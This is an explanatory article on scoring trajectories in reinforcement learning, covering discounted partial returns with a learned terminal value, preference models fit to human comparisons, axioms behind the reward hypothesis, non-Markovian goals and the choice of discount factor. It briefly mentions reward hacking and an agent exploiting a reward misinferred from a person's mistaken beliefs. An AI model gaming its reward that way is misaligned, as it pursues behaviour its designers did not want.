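# Scoring trajectories with a learned reward, a discount factor and an estimated terminal value

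## What a trajectory score is made of

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback called reward, a trajectory score is a single number for how good a whole sequence of situations and actions is. Planning programs use these scores to choose between courses of action. Researchers who train AI systems on human judgments also use them to model how a person compares two short clips of behaviour. The usual score has two parts. The first adds up the rewards along the sequence, giving less weight to later steps. The second estimates the further reward that can be expected from the final situation.

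Today researchers often get both the reward and the terminal value from neural networks fit to data. This creates a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A person judging a clip relies on what they want and what they believe will happen after it ends, but a program that learns from them receives only the judgment. Much of the work on these scores concerns whether the program can separate the person's wants from their beliefs.

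### States, rewards and values

In the standard setting, an agent acts and an environment responds. At each time step t the environment is in some state s_t, a description of the situation complete enough that knowing more about the past would not help to predict the future. In chess the state is roughly the position on the board. The agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, which may go on forever. A segment is a finite piece of a trajectory, such as a clip of a simulated robot that a person can watch in a few seconds.

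A reward r(s, a) is the number assigned to a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 after one step, 8.1 after two and about 3.5 after ten. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of infinity.

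The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. It depends on how the agent will act and how the environment will respond, so every value function is based on a policy and on beliefs about the environment, even if these are implicit.

Chess shows how far reward and value can differ. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a won position a reward of 1, a lost one −1, and all positions before the end of the game 0. A position in the middle of the game where the player is a queen ahead therefore has a reward of 0 but a high value, because it will probably lead to a win.

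### The formula

For a segment h that lasts T steps, the score is

U(h) = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t r(s_t, a_t) + γ^T V(s_T)

The sum is the partial return, which includes only the rewards inside the segment. T is the horizon, the number of steps whose rewards are added individually. V(s_T) is the terminal value, and the factor γ^T discounts it as if it were a single reward received at the last state. "Terminal" here means only that the state comes last. This use is unrelated to "terminal goals" in writing on alignment, which are things a person wants for their own sake.

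If the trajectory continues forever, its full return is exactly the sum of the discounted rewards from the first T steps and γ^T times the return from s_T onward. The clip ends before the second part can be observed, so the formula replaces that return with an estimate. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call the result the bootstrapped return because it relies on this estimate. Their version doesn't discount rewards within the segment, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1.

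If the task ends at s_T, no rewards remain to estimate, so V(s_T) is zero and the score is the ordinary return. If the segment has no steps, the score is just the estimate V(s_T). Between these two cases, the score of a longer segment depends more on the rewards of observed steps and less on V. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 in the terminal value shifts the score of a two-step segment by 0.81 and that of a twenty-step segment by about 0.12.

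### Two older uses of the same form

Marklund and Van Roy point out that reinforcement learning has long used this quantity under the name n-step return. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989 as a way for a program to improve its own value estimates. After n steps, the program uses the formula above to combine the n actual rewards with its current estimate for the state it has reached. It then moves its estimate for the earlier state part of the way towards that total. With n = 1, the total consists of one reward and an estimate. If the program waits until the task is over, it needs no estimate. Using one estimate to improve another is called "bootstrapping".

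Control engineers use the same form, but they usually minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. They add a running cost for each stage to a final cost that approximates everything later. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces the idea to the folklore of optimal control and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s, when it also entered chemical process control. In model predictive control, which grew out of this work, a controller searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. Engineers usually leave out the discount factor in this method.

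Bertsekas finds much the same architecture in two game programs, TD-Gammon, which played backgammon in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. Each searches some moves ahead, then uses a neural network, trained beforehand, to evaluate the positions where the search stops. AlphaZero's network also proposes moves, but they are too inaccurate to play without the search. The terminal estimate accounts for the rest of the game, which the search cannot reach, and a few moves of search can often correct the network's errors.

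Both traditions use the score to choose actions or improve predictions. In learning from human comparisons, the score U(h) is instead a hypothesis that a person tends to pick the higher-scoring of two segments.

### Why the parts are learned

The terminal value is hard to compute even when the rewards are known. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it can be calculated exactly for simple problems, such as deterministic ones with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. For other problems, engineers usually approximate it, often with learning algorithms. In chess, for example, IBM's 1990s machine Deep Blue scored positions with a handmade formula that counted pieces and weighed positional features. Later programs used a learned function instead.

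The reward can sometimes be specified by hand. A control engineer can often write down the running cost, and the rules of chess define winning. Van Roy observes that this stops working in more complex domains, where there may be infinitely many states, and even a long finite list would take a person too much time and thought. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah considers an AI system that maximizes an explicit utility function over whole histories, and points out that small mistakes in writing such a function by hand can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses with data, so one might hope to learn the function from human behaviour instead. Beren Millidge, in *agi will have learnt utility functions*, expects advanced agents to need learned utilities for similar reasons.

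A learned reward is still an estimate. Van Roy thinks learning a reward from choices often works better than encoding it by hand, but remains prone to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

### A worked example

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and a walker moves one cell left or right at each step. Every step gives a reward of -1. Stepping into cell 4 adds 10 to that step's reward and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

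The best policy always walks right, and we can calculate its values by working backwards. From cell 3, one step finishes the task, so the value is −1 + 10 = 9. From cell 2, the walker receives −1 and reaches cell 3 one step later, so the value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The same calculation gives 5.39 for cell 1 and 3.85 for cell 0. Cell 4 has value 0 because the walker collects the 10 on entering it.

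Segments A and B both start in cell 1. Segment A goes 1, 2, 3, and segment B goes 1, 0, 1. Each consists of two ordinary steps, so each has a partial return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The partial return is therefore the same for walking towards the prize as for walking away from it and coming back.

Their scores differ because their terminal values differ. A ends in cell 3 and scores −1.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. B ends in cell 1 and scores −1.9 + 0.81 × 5.39 = 2.47. A's score equals the value of cell 1, where it began, because A makes the best move at every step. B scores 2.92 less entirely because of its first move, since its second move, stepping right from cell 0, was the best one available.

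To connect scores with what people choose, researchers need a choice model, a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The most common is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(U(A) − U(B))})

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. If the score is the partial return alone, A and B tie and the rule gives A 50%. With the terminal value included, A leads by 2.92 and the rule gives it about 95%. Van Roy makes the same point using a grid with a single treasure. Someone judging by partial return would be indifferent among all trajectories that stop short of the treasure, while real people would probably favour those that approach it. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the logistic rule with partial returns in 2017, and Marklund and Van Roy apply the same rule to the bootstrapped return.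 Experiments are needed to determine which score people actually use.

Only the difference between scores enters the rule, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, but their scale matters. Dividing every cost and prize in the corridor by ten shrinks the gap to 0.29 and gives A a probability of only 57%, although the walker's best route stays the same. The scale of a learned reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose as well as what they prefer. Discounting also affects the gap. With γ = 1, the scores become 7 and 5, and A's probability is 88%.

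All these figures assume a walker who heads straight for cell 4 and a person who understands the corridor. The table keeps the rewards and the discount fixed and changes only those assumptions. In the middle column, the walker chooses left or right with equal probability, and a step left from cell 0 keeps it there, with the usual penalty. The last column gives the values assigned by someone who wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a step left from cell 0 leads to cell 4. This column adapts an example from Marklund and Van Roy, in which a person has the same mistaken belief about a grid.

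| Cell | Best policy, correct beliefs | Coin-toss policy, correct beliefs | Best policy, belief in wraparound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | −4.78 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.39 | −3.62 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | −1.04 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.53 | 9 |

Two people compare a single step from cell 1 to cell 2 with a single step from cell 1 to cell 0. The person with correct beliefs scores them 5.39 and 2.47 and picks the step to the right about 95% of the time. The person who believes in the wraparound scores them 5.39 and 7.1 and picks the step to the left about 85% of the time. Both attach the same reward to getting the walker to cell 4 quickly, but their choices differ because their value functions do. A program that attributed the second person's choices to reward alone would infer a reward for being in cell 0, and an agent trained on that reward would have an incentive to go there and stay.

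### The decisions in order

Each choice in designing a trajectory score limits the later ones. The designer first decides whether a sum of per-step rewards can express the preferences at all. If it can't, no discount factor or terminal value will fix the problem. The discount factor comes next, followed by the horizon and the terminal value, because γ^T determines how much the last state counts. The designer then picks a model of how people compare segments, fits the reward and the terminal value to their comparisons, and checks that the fitted reward doesn't include estimated value. Finally, the designer asks what a capable agent would do if it tried to maximize the score.

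## Deciding whether a sum of per-step rewards can express the preferences

A discounted sum values each step of a trajectory on its own. Only some preferences have that form, but many reinforcement learning researchers assume that all goals do, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In Richard Sutton's wording, goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a received signal. Since 2019, researchers have worked out which conditions on preferences would make the hypothesis true. Conditions on how preferences handle chance guarantee that every trajectory can be assigned a number, and conditions on how they handle time guarantee that this number can be split into per-step rewards.

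### From preferences to a number

Suppose a person has preferences over trajectories and over lotteries between them, such as a coin toss between a safe delivery and a crash. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for such preferences. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain the other two with snacks in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Under continuity, someone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate is indifferent between the banana and some gamble between the apple and the chocolate.

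Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U. Only the zero point and the unit of U are arbitrary.

The theorem applies directly to trajectories, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that it treats each one as an independent item. It makes a weak version of the reward hypothesis trivially true because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, a designer can define a step's reward as the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to U, but calculating them may require remembering the entire past. It is harder to determine when a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, is enough.

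### The conditions on time

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility in 1960. His stationarity condition applies to two consumption streams that are identical in the first period. Removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier must not change how the person ranks the two streams.

Most economic work in this tradition assumed that outcomes were certain. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the idea to an agent in an environment where outcomes depend on chance. He defines preferences over "prospects", which pair a starting state with the policy followed from then on. He avoids defining them over trajectories alone because a person's ranking of trajectories can be ambiguous. If a robot drives along the edge of a roof and happens not to fall, one person may judge the outcome and another the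 risk of falling. People who compare clips face the same ambiguity.

Pitis adds three axioms to the four about chance:

- If two policies produce identical behaviour from a state, they are equally good there.
- The agent ranks plans for what to do after its next action in the same way before and after taking that action. This is dynamic consistency, which Pitis compares to Koopmans's stationarity.
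- Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of following the first plan forever as n grows.

From these he derives a recursion for taking action a in state s and following policy Π afterwards:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The proof uses the fact that the zero and unit of U are arbitrary. Dynamic consistency means that utilities measured before and after the step rank all future plans the same way. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit, so R is the shift in zero and Γ is the change of unit.

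Γ acts as a discount factor, but it can vary by state and action. It can exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the weight on distant rewards eventually approaches zero. The economists Meyer and Epstein derived the same recursion with a factor of at most 1, because they required every conceivable trajectory to have a bounded utility. Pitis thinks this is too strict, since some trajectories can't occur. For example, a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it makes the same pawn move three times in a row.

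Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result for trajectories using an axiom they call memorylessness, under which a shared past never changes the ranking of two futures. The designer then needs two numbers per transition, a reward and a multiplier, instead of one number per trajectory.

Bowling and colleagues replace this with an axiom that specifies the discount, temporal γ-indifference. Write x·A for a future A with one extra step x in front. The axiom requires the extra step to shrink the difference between any two futures by a factor γ(x) between 0 and 1:

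U(x·A) − U(x·B) = γ(x) · [U(A) − U(B)]

They state it as indifference between two lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose a utility function. When γ(x) = 1, for instance, a coin toss between x·A and B must be exactly as good as one between x·B and A. The person doesn't mind which of the two futures is delayed. The Markov reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(x) be the utility of the step x alone. Then

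U(x·A) = r(x) + γ(x) · U(A)

Setting γ(x) = 1 everywhere gives a plain sum. The trajectory score in the previous section needs the same γ at every step, which is an additional assumption.

The axioms describe how coherent preferences fit together, and people often violate them. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour. He attributes such violations to people's limited rationality. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from the behaviour those goals produce. A program that learns from comparisons is given only the behaviour, so if a discounted sum fits the data badly, the person's goals may not have that form, or the person may have chosen inconsistently.

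### Why the recursion permits a terminal value

If γ is constant, applying the recursion T times gives the trajectory score from the previous section, with γ^T U(rest) in place of the estimate γ^T V(s_T). Here U(rest) is the exact utility of everything after the T steps.

Replacing U(rest) with V(s_T) requires two of the properties above. Since U ranks lotteries by their expectation, an average over the possible continuations can replace the unknown one. Since preferences about the future don't depend on the past, that average depends only on the last state, a policy and beliefs about the environment. If the past did matter, two clips that end in the same state could require different terminal values.

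A varying discount changes only the weights. The terminal value's weight is the product of the discount factors along the segment, so it is 0.45 after two steps with factors 0.9 and 0.5.

### The cliff walk

Pitis shows with an example that reasonable preferences can rule out a constant discount. A walker moves forever in one direction along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. The designer values walking the low path forever at 100, the high path at 50 and the middle path at 0. Dropping from the middle to the low path immediately is worth 80, and going from high to middle to low without delay is worth 70. Waiting one step before starting either descent lowers its value by 10.

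Suppose the state is the walker's current path and γ is constant. One step along the middle path, followed by a descent worth 80, must total 70, so the reward for the middle step is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle step therefore earns 10 − 10γ more. Repeating a step forever divides its reward by 1 − γ, so staying on the middle path is worth 10 more than staying on the high path for any γ below 1. The designer wanted it to be worth 50 less. With γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, instead of the intended 0 and 50.

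The preferences satisfy all seven axioms, and a discount that varies by step reproduces them. Pitis gives one set of numbers that works:

| Step | Reward | Factor applied to what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| High to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on high | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. Taking one step along the high path before descending is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required.

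For any constant discount γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward that still gives the optimal policy and its values correctly, and the errors affect only inferior plans. In the cliff walk, a walker on the high path should still descend at once. But suppose it compares only two plans, staying high forever, which is worth 50 under the numbers in the table, and dropping to the middle path for good, which is worth −2. The constant-discount reward with γ = 0.9 gives these plans −30 and −20, so the walker would wrongly choose to drop to the middle path.

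Errors in ranking inferior plans matter in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. They consider this too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the policies it does find. Human comparisons raise the same problem, since the clips often show flawed behaviour.

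### Goals that depend on history

Some goals depend on information that the state doesn't contain. Suppose a robot should photograph a landmark once, so the first visit is worth 10 and later visits are worth nothing. If the state records only the robot's position, the first and second visits have the same state and action, so a Markov reward must give them the same reward.

The terminal value has the same problem. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two clips end one step away from the landmark. In the first, the robot visits the landmark and steps back. In the second, it waits for two steps. The first clip should score 10, because no reward remains. The second should score 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, because the robot can still collect the 10 on its next step. If V depends only on position, both clips get the same terminal value and the gap becomes 10 instead of 1.9. The logistic rule would then predict that people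 choose the first clip almost always, instead of 87% of the time.

Adding a bit to the state that records whether the robot has visited the landmark fixes both problems. The reward is 10 only when the bit is 0, and the terminal value can differ between the two clips. However, the bit doubles the number of states, and tracking ten landmarks this way multiplies it by 1,024.

Pitis describes a general version of this repair. Two histories that end in the same state can share an enlarged state if they lead to the same preferences over all future policies. The designer keeps only the distinctions that affect later choices, although there may still be infinitely many. A reward machine similarly tracks progress through a task, but with a finite number of internal states. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce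 some rankings of policies that Markov rewards on the original states can't.

### Objectives with different discounts

History can also matter when each goal, taken separately, has a Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

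| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow, and playing for one more day before working again scores highest. It therefore postpones work every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

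Pitis proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the objectives' discounts can differ. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the axioms about chance and dynamic consistency, to be indifferent whenever every objective is, and to take every objective into account. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between two futures under each objective, so that the combined difference is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. Adding one step before both futures changes it to w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Dynamic consistency requires the combined difference to shrink by a single factor γ, to γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two expressions are equal for all D₁ and D₂ only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

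Multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step fixes the problem. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever from day two is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. Tracking the weights adds one number per objective to the state, whereas storing complete histories would make the state space grow exponentially with their length.

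Under the repair, the first day's preferences also determine what happens on every later day. Pitis proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which the influence of older preferences gradually fades. The issue arises whenever one agent serves several people, such as a household robot working for a couple who differ in patience.

### Which tasks have no Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer could define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of fixed length. They prove that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express.

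In one example with two states and two actions, the designer accepts any policy that uses a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states. The two policies that repeat an action are then optimal too, so no reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal. Rewards can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason.

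Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a known, finite environment, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the answer depends on the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

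Bowling and colleagues trace the two-action failure to their axiom about time. Whether an action is good depends on what the agent did in the other state, so the past changes the ranking of futures. Later work by Abel and others resolved this case by using a richer state.

Adding memory to the state can also often handle risk aversion. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A designer could model this preference with the square root of the total return. Two steps of 5 should then be worth √10, or about 3.16, but adding their separate square roots gives 4.47. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward on the original states can reproduce such a curved function of the return. If the task has no discounting and the state includes the running total, each step's reward can be the increase in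 the square root of that total, so the rewards add up to the square root of the total return.

Memory doesn't help when preferences violate the axioms about chance. For tasks with several rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes giving one reward strict priority over another, maximizing the worst-performing objective, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for another.

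Maximizing the lower of two objectives' expected returns violates independence. If one policy has expected returns of 1 and 0, and another has 0 and 1, the lower return is 0 for both, so the designer is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between them gives an expected return of 0.5 on each objective, so the designer prefers the coin toss to either policy. Bowling and colleagues find that constraints on expected returns can violate both independence and continuity.

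Designers can instead keep several rewards separate, which means giving up the single score U(h). *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with multiple components that characterizes it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic preferences, in which a lower priority matters only when the higher ones are tied.

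Skalse and Abate also identify "modal" tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether an agent satisfies this depends on what it could have done as well as what it did, so identical trajectories can deserve different judgments in different environments. Making the reward depend on more of the trajectory's history won't distinguish them.

### Scoring the whole trajectory

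A designer could replace the sum with a network trained to map a complete trajectory to one number. With enough capacity, such a network can represent any consistent ranking of a finite set of trajectories, including rankings that depend on first visits, the order of events or the running total. Some of the limits above still apply, because an agent that maximizes the network's expected output satisfies independence, and the trajectory leaves out what the agent could have done.

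The network also has much more to learn. In a corridor of five cells with two moves in each, a Markov reward consists of ten numbers. There are 5 × 2^10 = 5,120 different ten-step trajectories and more than five million twenty-step ones. A network can generalize, so it doesn't need an example of each, but it has to learn the regularities that are built into a sum from the data. This is why Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

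A whole-trajectory score also makes training an agent harder. The agent gets one number at the end and no indication of which steps raised or lowered it. The designer could score every partial trajectory and use the change in score at each step as the reward, but a network trained only on complete clips may give unreliable scores to fragments. With a whole-trajectory score, the best action in general depends on the entire past. The designer also can't cut the trajectory at s_T and add V(s_T), because the value of the remaining steps may depend on how the agent reached s_T.

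For short tasks with plenty of comparisons, these drawbacks may be acceptable. For longer tasks, it is usually better to try adding a little information to the state first, because this keeps the recursion. A whole-trajectory network can still serve as a check. If it predicts new comparisons much better than a sum of rewards does, the sum is failing to capture part of the preferences.

A partial return that does worse than a whole-trajectory network may be missing a terminal value rather than history. In the previous section's corridor, only the terminal value separated the two clips. A whole-trajectory network could learn to favour the better clip from its final cell alone and would easily beat a partial return. The fair comparison is therefore with a sum that includes a terminal value.

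The network predicts better, but it has a drawback for alignment because its single output has no separate term for a person's mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that the corridor wraps around.

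## Setting the discount factor

If a discounted sum fits the preferences, the designer next chooses γ. It can represent a person's impatience, the chance that a process stops, or a compromise that makes learning easier. Impatience and the chance of stopping affect how good a trajectory is for the person, so they belong in the score U(h). A designer who lowers γ to make learning easier should still judge the results with the original γ, because ease of learning doesn't affect how good a trajectory is for the person.

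### Impatience, interruption and noise

Discounting can reflect impatience, but even a perfectly patient person should discount future rewards if the process might stop. Suppose the process continues with probability γ after every step and otherwise ends for good. A reward t steps away then arrives with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. The process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This equivalence holds only if the risk of stopping is the same at every step. If the agent can influence that risk, for example by recharging a battery, the designer should model the ending as part of the environment or let the discount depend on the state.

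To account for both impatience and the risk of stopping, multiply the discount factor for impatience by the probability of continuing at each step. A person whose own factor is 0.99 and who faces a 2% risk of stopping at each step should use 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97. Designers can easily count the same risk twice. If a simulator already has a 1% chance of ending after each step and the designer also sets γ = 0.99 to represent that risk, the combined factor is about 0.98, which corresponds to an expected length of about 50 steps instead of 100.

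A program that learns from people should distinguish their impatience, which is a preference, from their estimate of the chance of stopping, which is a belief and may be wrong. Suppose a patient person thinks a robot has a 5% chance of breaking down at each step, when the real figure is 1%. They will compare plans as if γ were 0.95. An agent that copies this factor also copies the mistake, and will neglect long projects that the person would favour if they knew how reliable the robot was.

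Another reason to lower γ is to reduce noise in value estimates. Learning algorithms often estimate a value by averaging the returns of sampled trajectories, and these returns vary less when later rewards have less weight. If each reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted return of an endless trajectory has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 for γ = 0.9, 7.1 for γ = 0.99 and 22.4 for γ = 0.999. But lowering γ also changes the quantity being estimated, and the person may not care about the new one.

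### Effective horizon and half-life

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of the weights on all steps. The half-life, ln 2 / (−ln γ), is the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much, and is roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon. The last two columns of the table give the discounted values of a reward of 10 after 50 steps and a reward of 1 after one step.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight after 100 steps | 10 after 50 steps | 1 after 1 step |
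|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 6.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 9.51 | 0.999 |

The agent prefers the larger reward when 10γ^50 exceeds γ, or equivalently when γ^49 exceeds 0.1. The preference therefore reverses at γ ≈ 0.954. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.96 is enough to make the agent wait for the larger reward instead of taking the small early one.

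Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. A reward at the horizon keeps about 37% of its original weight, and the steps beyond it hold about 37% of the total weight. A large enough reward can matter from much further away. Even with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10,000 after 50 steps is worth about 52 now.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can also overstate how far ahead a planner looks in practice. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that pursues only reward with one that also values information, in tasks where an agent can gather observations before answering. In two tasks that call for several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, making about two observations in one task and six in the other. Both were still effectively myopic at γ = 0.95, where the effective horizon is 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking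 planner succeeded 22 and 7 percentage points more often than the reward-only planner, much as it did without discounting.

How quickly a discount factor reduces the weight of future rewards depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, the weight halves about every 3.5 seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second, but takes more than two months to halve for a program that acts once a day. If the designer makes the steps ten times shorter, they have to replace γ with its tenth root to keep the same discounting over time, for example changing 0.9 to about 0.9895.

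### As γ approaches 1

Pitis notes that researchers have traditionally used γ = 1 for tasks that end and a fixed γ below 1 for tasks that continue forever, where the undiscounted sum of rewards is usually infinite.

Multiplying the discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, because the weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over more steps. For a fixed policy in a finite environment, this weighted average approaches the long-run average reward per step, g.

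Suppose plan A earns 1 at every step, and plan B earns nothing for 20 steps and then 1.5 at every step. A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth 1.5γ^20/(1 − γ), so B is worth more when γ exceeds about 0.980. B also has the higher average reward, 1.5 compared with 1. However, a finite gain or loss does not change the long-run average, so an agent that maximized average reward would be indifferent between B and a version of B that began with a loss of 1,000.

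In 1962, David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard that requires a policy to be optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. A Blackwell optimal policy maximizes the average reward and also avoids the needless loss of 1,000.

The limit has a consequence for the terminal value. When γ is close to 1,

V(s) ≈ g/(1 − γ) + b(s)

where b(s) is the total amount by which the rewards after state s exceed or fall short of the average. For plan B, b is −30 at the start, because the first 20 steps each fall 1.5 short. If every state leads to the same long-run average, the large term g/(1 − γ) is the same for all clips and cancels from every comparison. What remains of the score is

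Σ (r_t − g) + b(s_T)

so each step counts by how far its reward differs from the average.

If the states lead to different averages, the large term doesn't cancel. Suppose one clip ends in a state where the agent can earn 0.01 more per step forever. This raises its score relative to the other clip's by about 10 when γ = 0.999 and about 100 when γ = 0.9999. Under the logistic rule, either figure makes the choice almost certain. When γ is very close to 1, small errors in the estimated long-run averages can therefore change the score a lot.

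### Planning with a lower γ than the one that counts

Even when the designer knows the right γ, a planner may do better with a lower one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is used to measure the agent's performance, from the guidance discount factor, which the planner uses to choose a policy. Their planner estimates transition probabilities from data and plans as if the estimates were exact.

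Suppose a planner can take 15 now and stop, or try for a state that pays 1 at every step forever, starting one step later. The attempt has a 10% chance of success and earns nothing if it fails. With an evaluation factor of 0.99, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so taking 15 is better. But the planner has seen only five attempts, two of which happened to succeed, so it estimates the chance of success at 40%. With γ = 0.99, it values the attempt at 0.4 × 99 = 39.6 and wrongly chooses it. With γ = 0.9, it values the attempt at 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and takes the 15.

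If the chance really had been 40%, the agent would have lost 24.6 by using the lower γ. A low γ reduces the damage from errors about the distant future but also discards accurate information about it.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a lower γ as protection against overfitting, which happens when a learner has so many options that it picks one suited to accidents in its data. They fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, and it takes the largest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. Unless the maximum reward is available in every state, some γ below 1 allows at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024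 policies.

Their main theorem limits the planning loss, the largest amount by which the planner's policy can fall short of the best one from any starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(γ_eval − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / (2n) )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies in the set just described. The first term is the loss from using a γ other than γ_eval, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from the model's inaccuracy, and it rises with γ and shrinks as n grows.

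The bound shows the direction of the trade-off, but it is too loose for choosing a value of γ. If γ_eval is 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100R_max, yet at γ = 0.9 the bound's first term alone is 90R_max.

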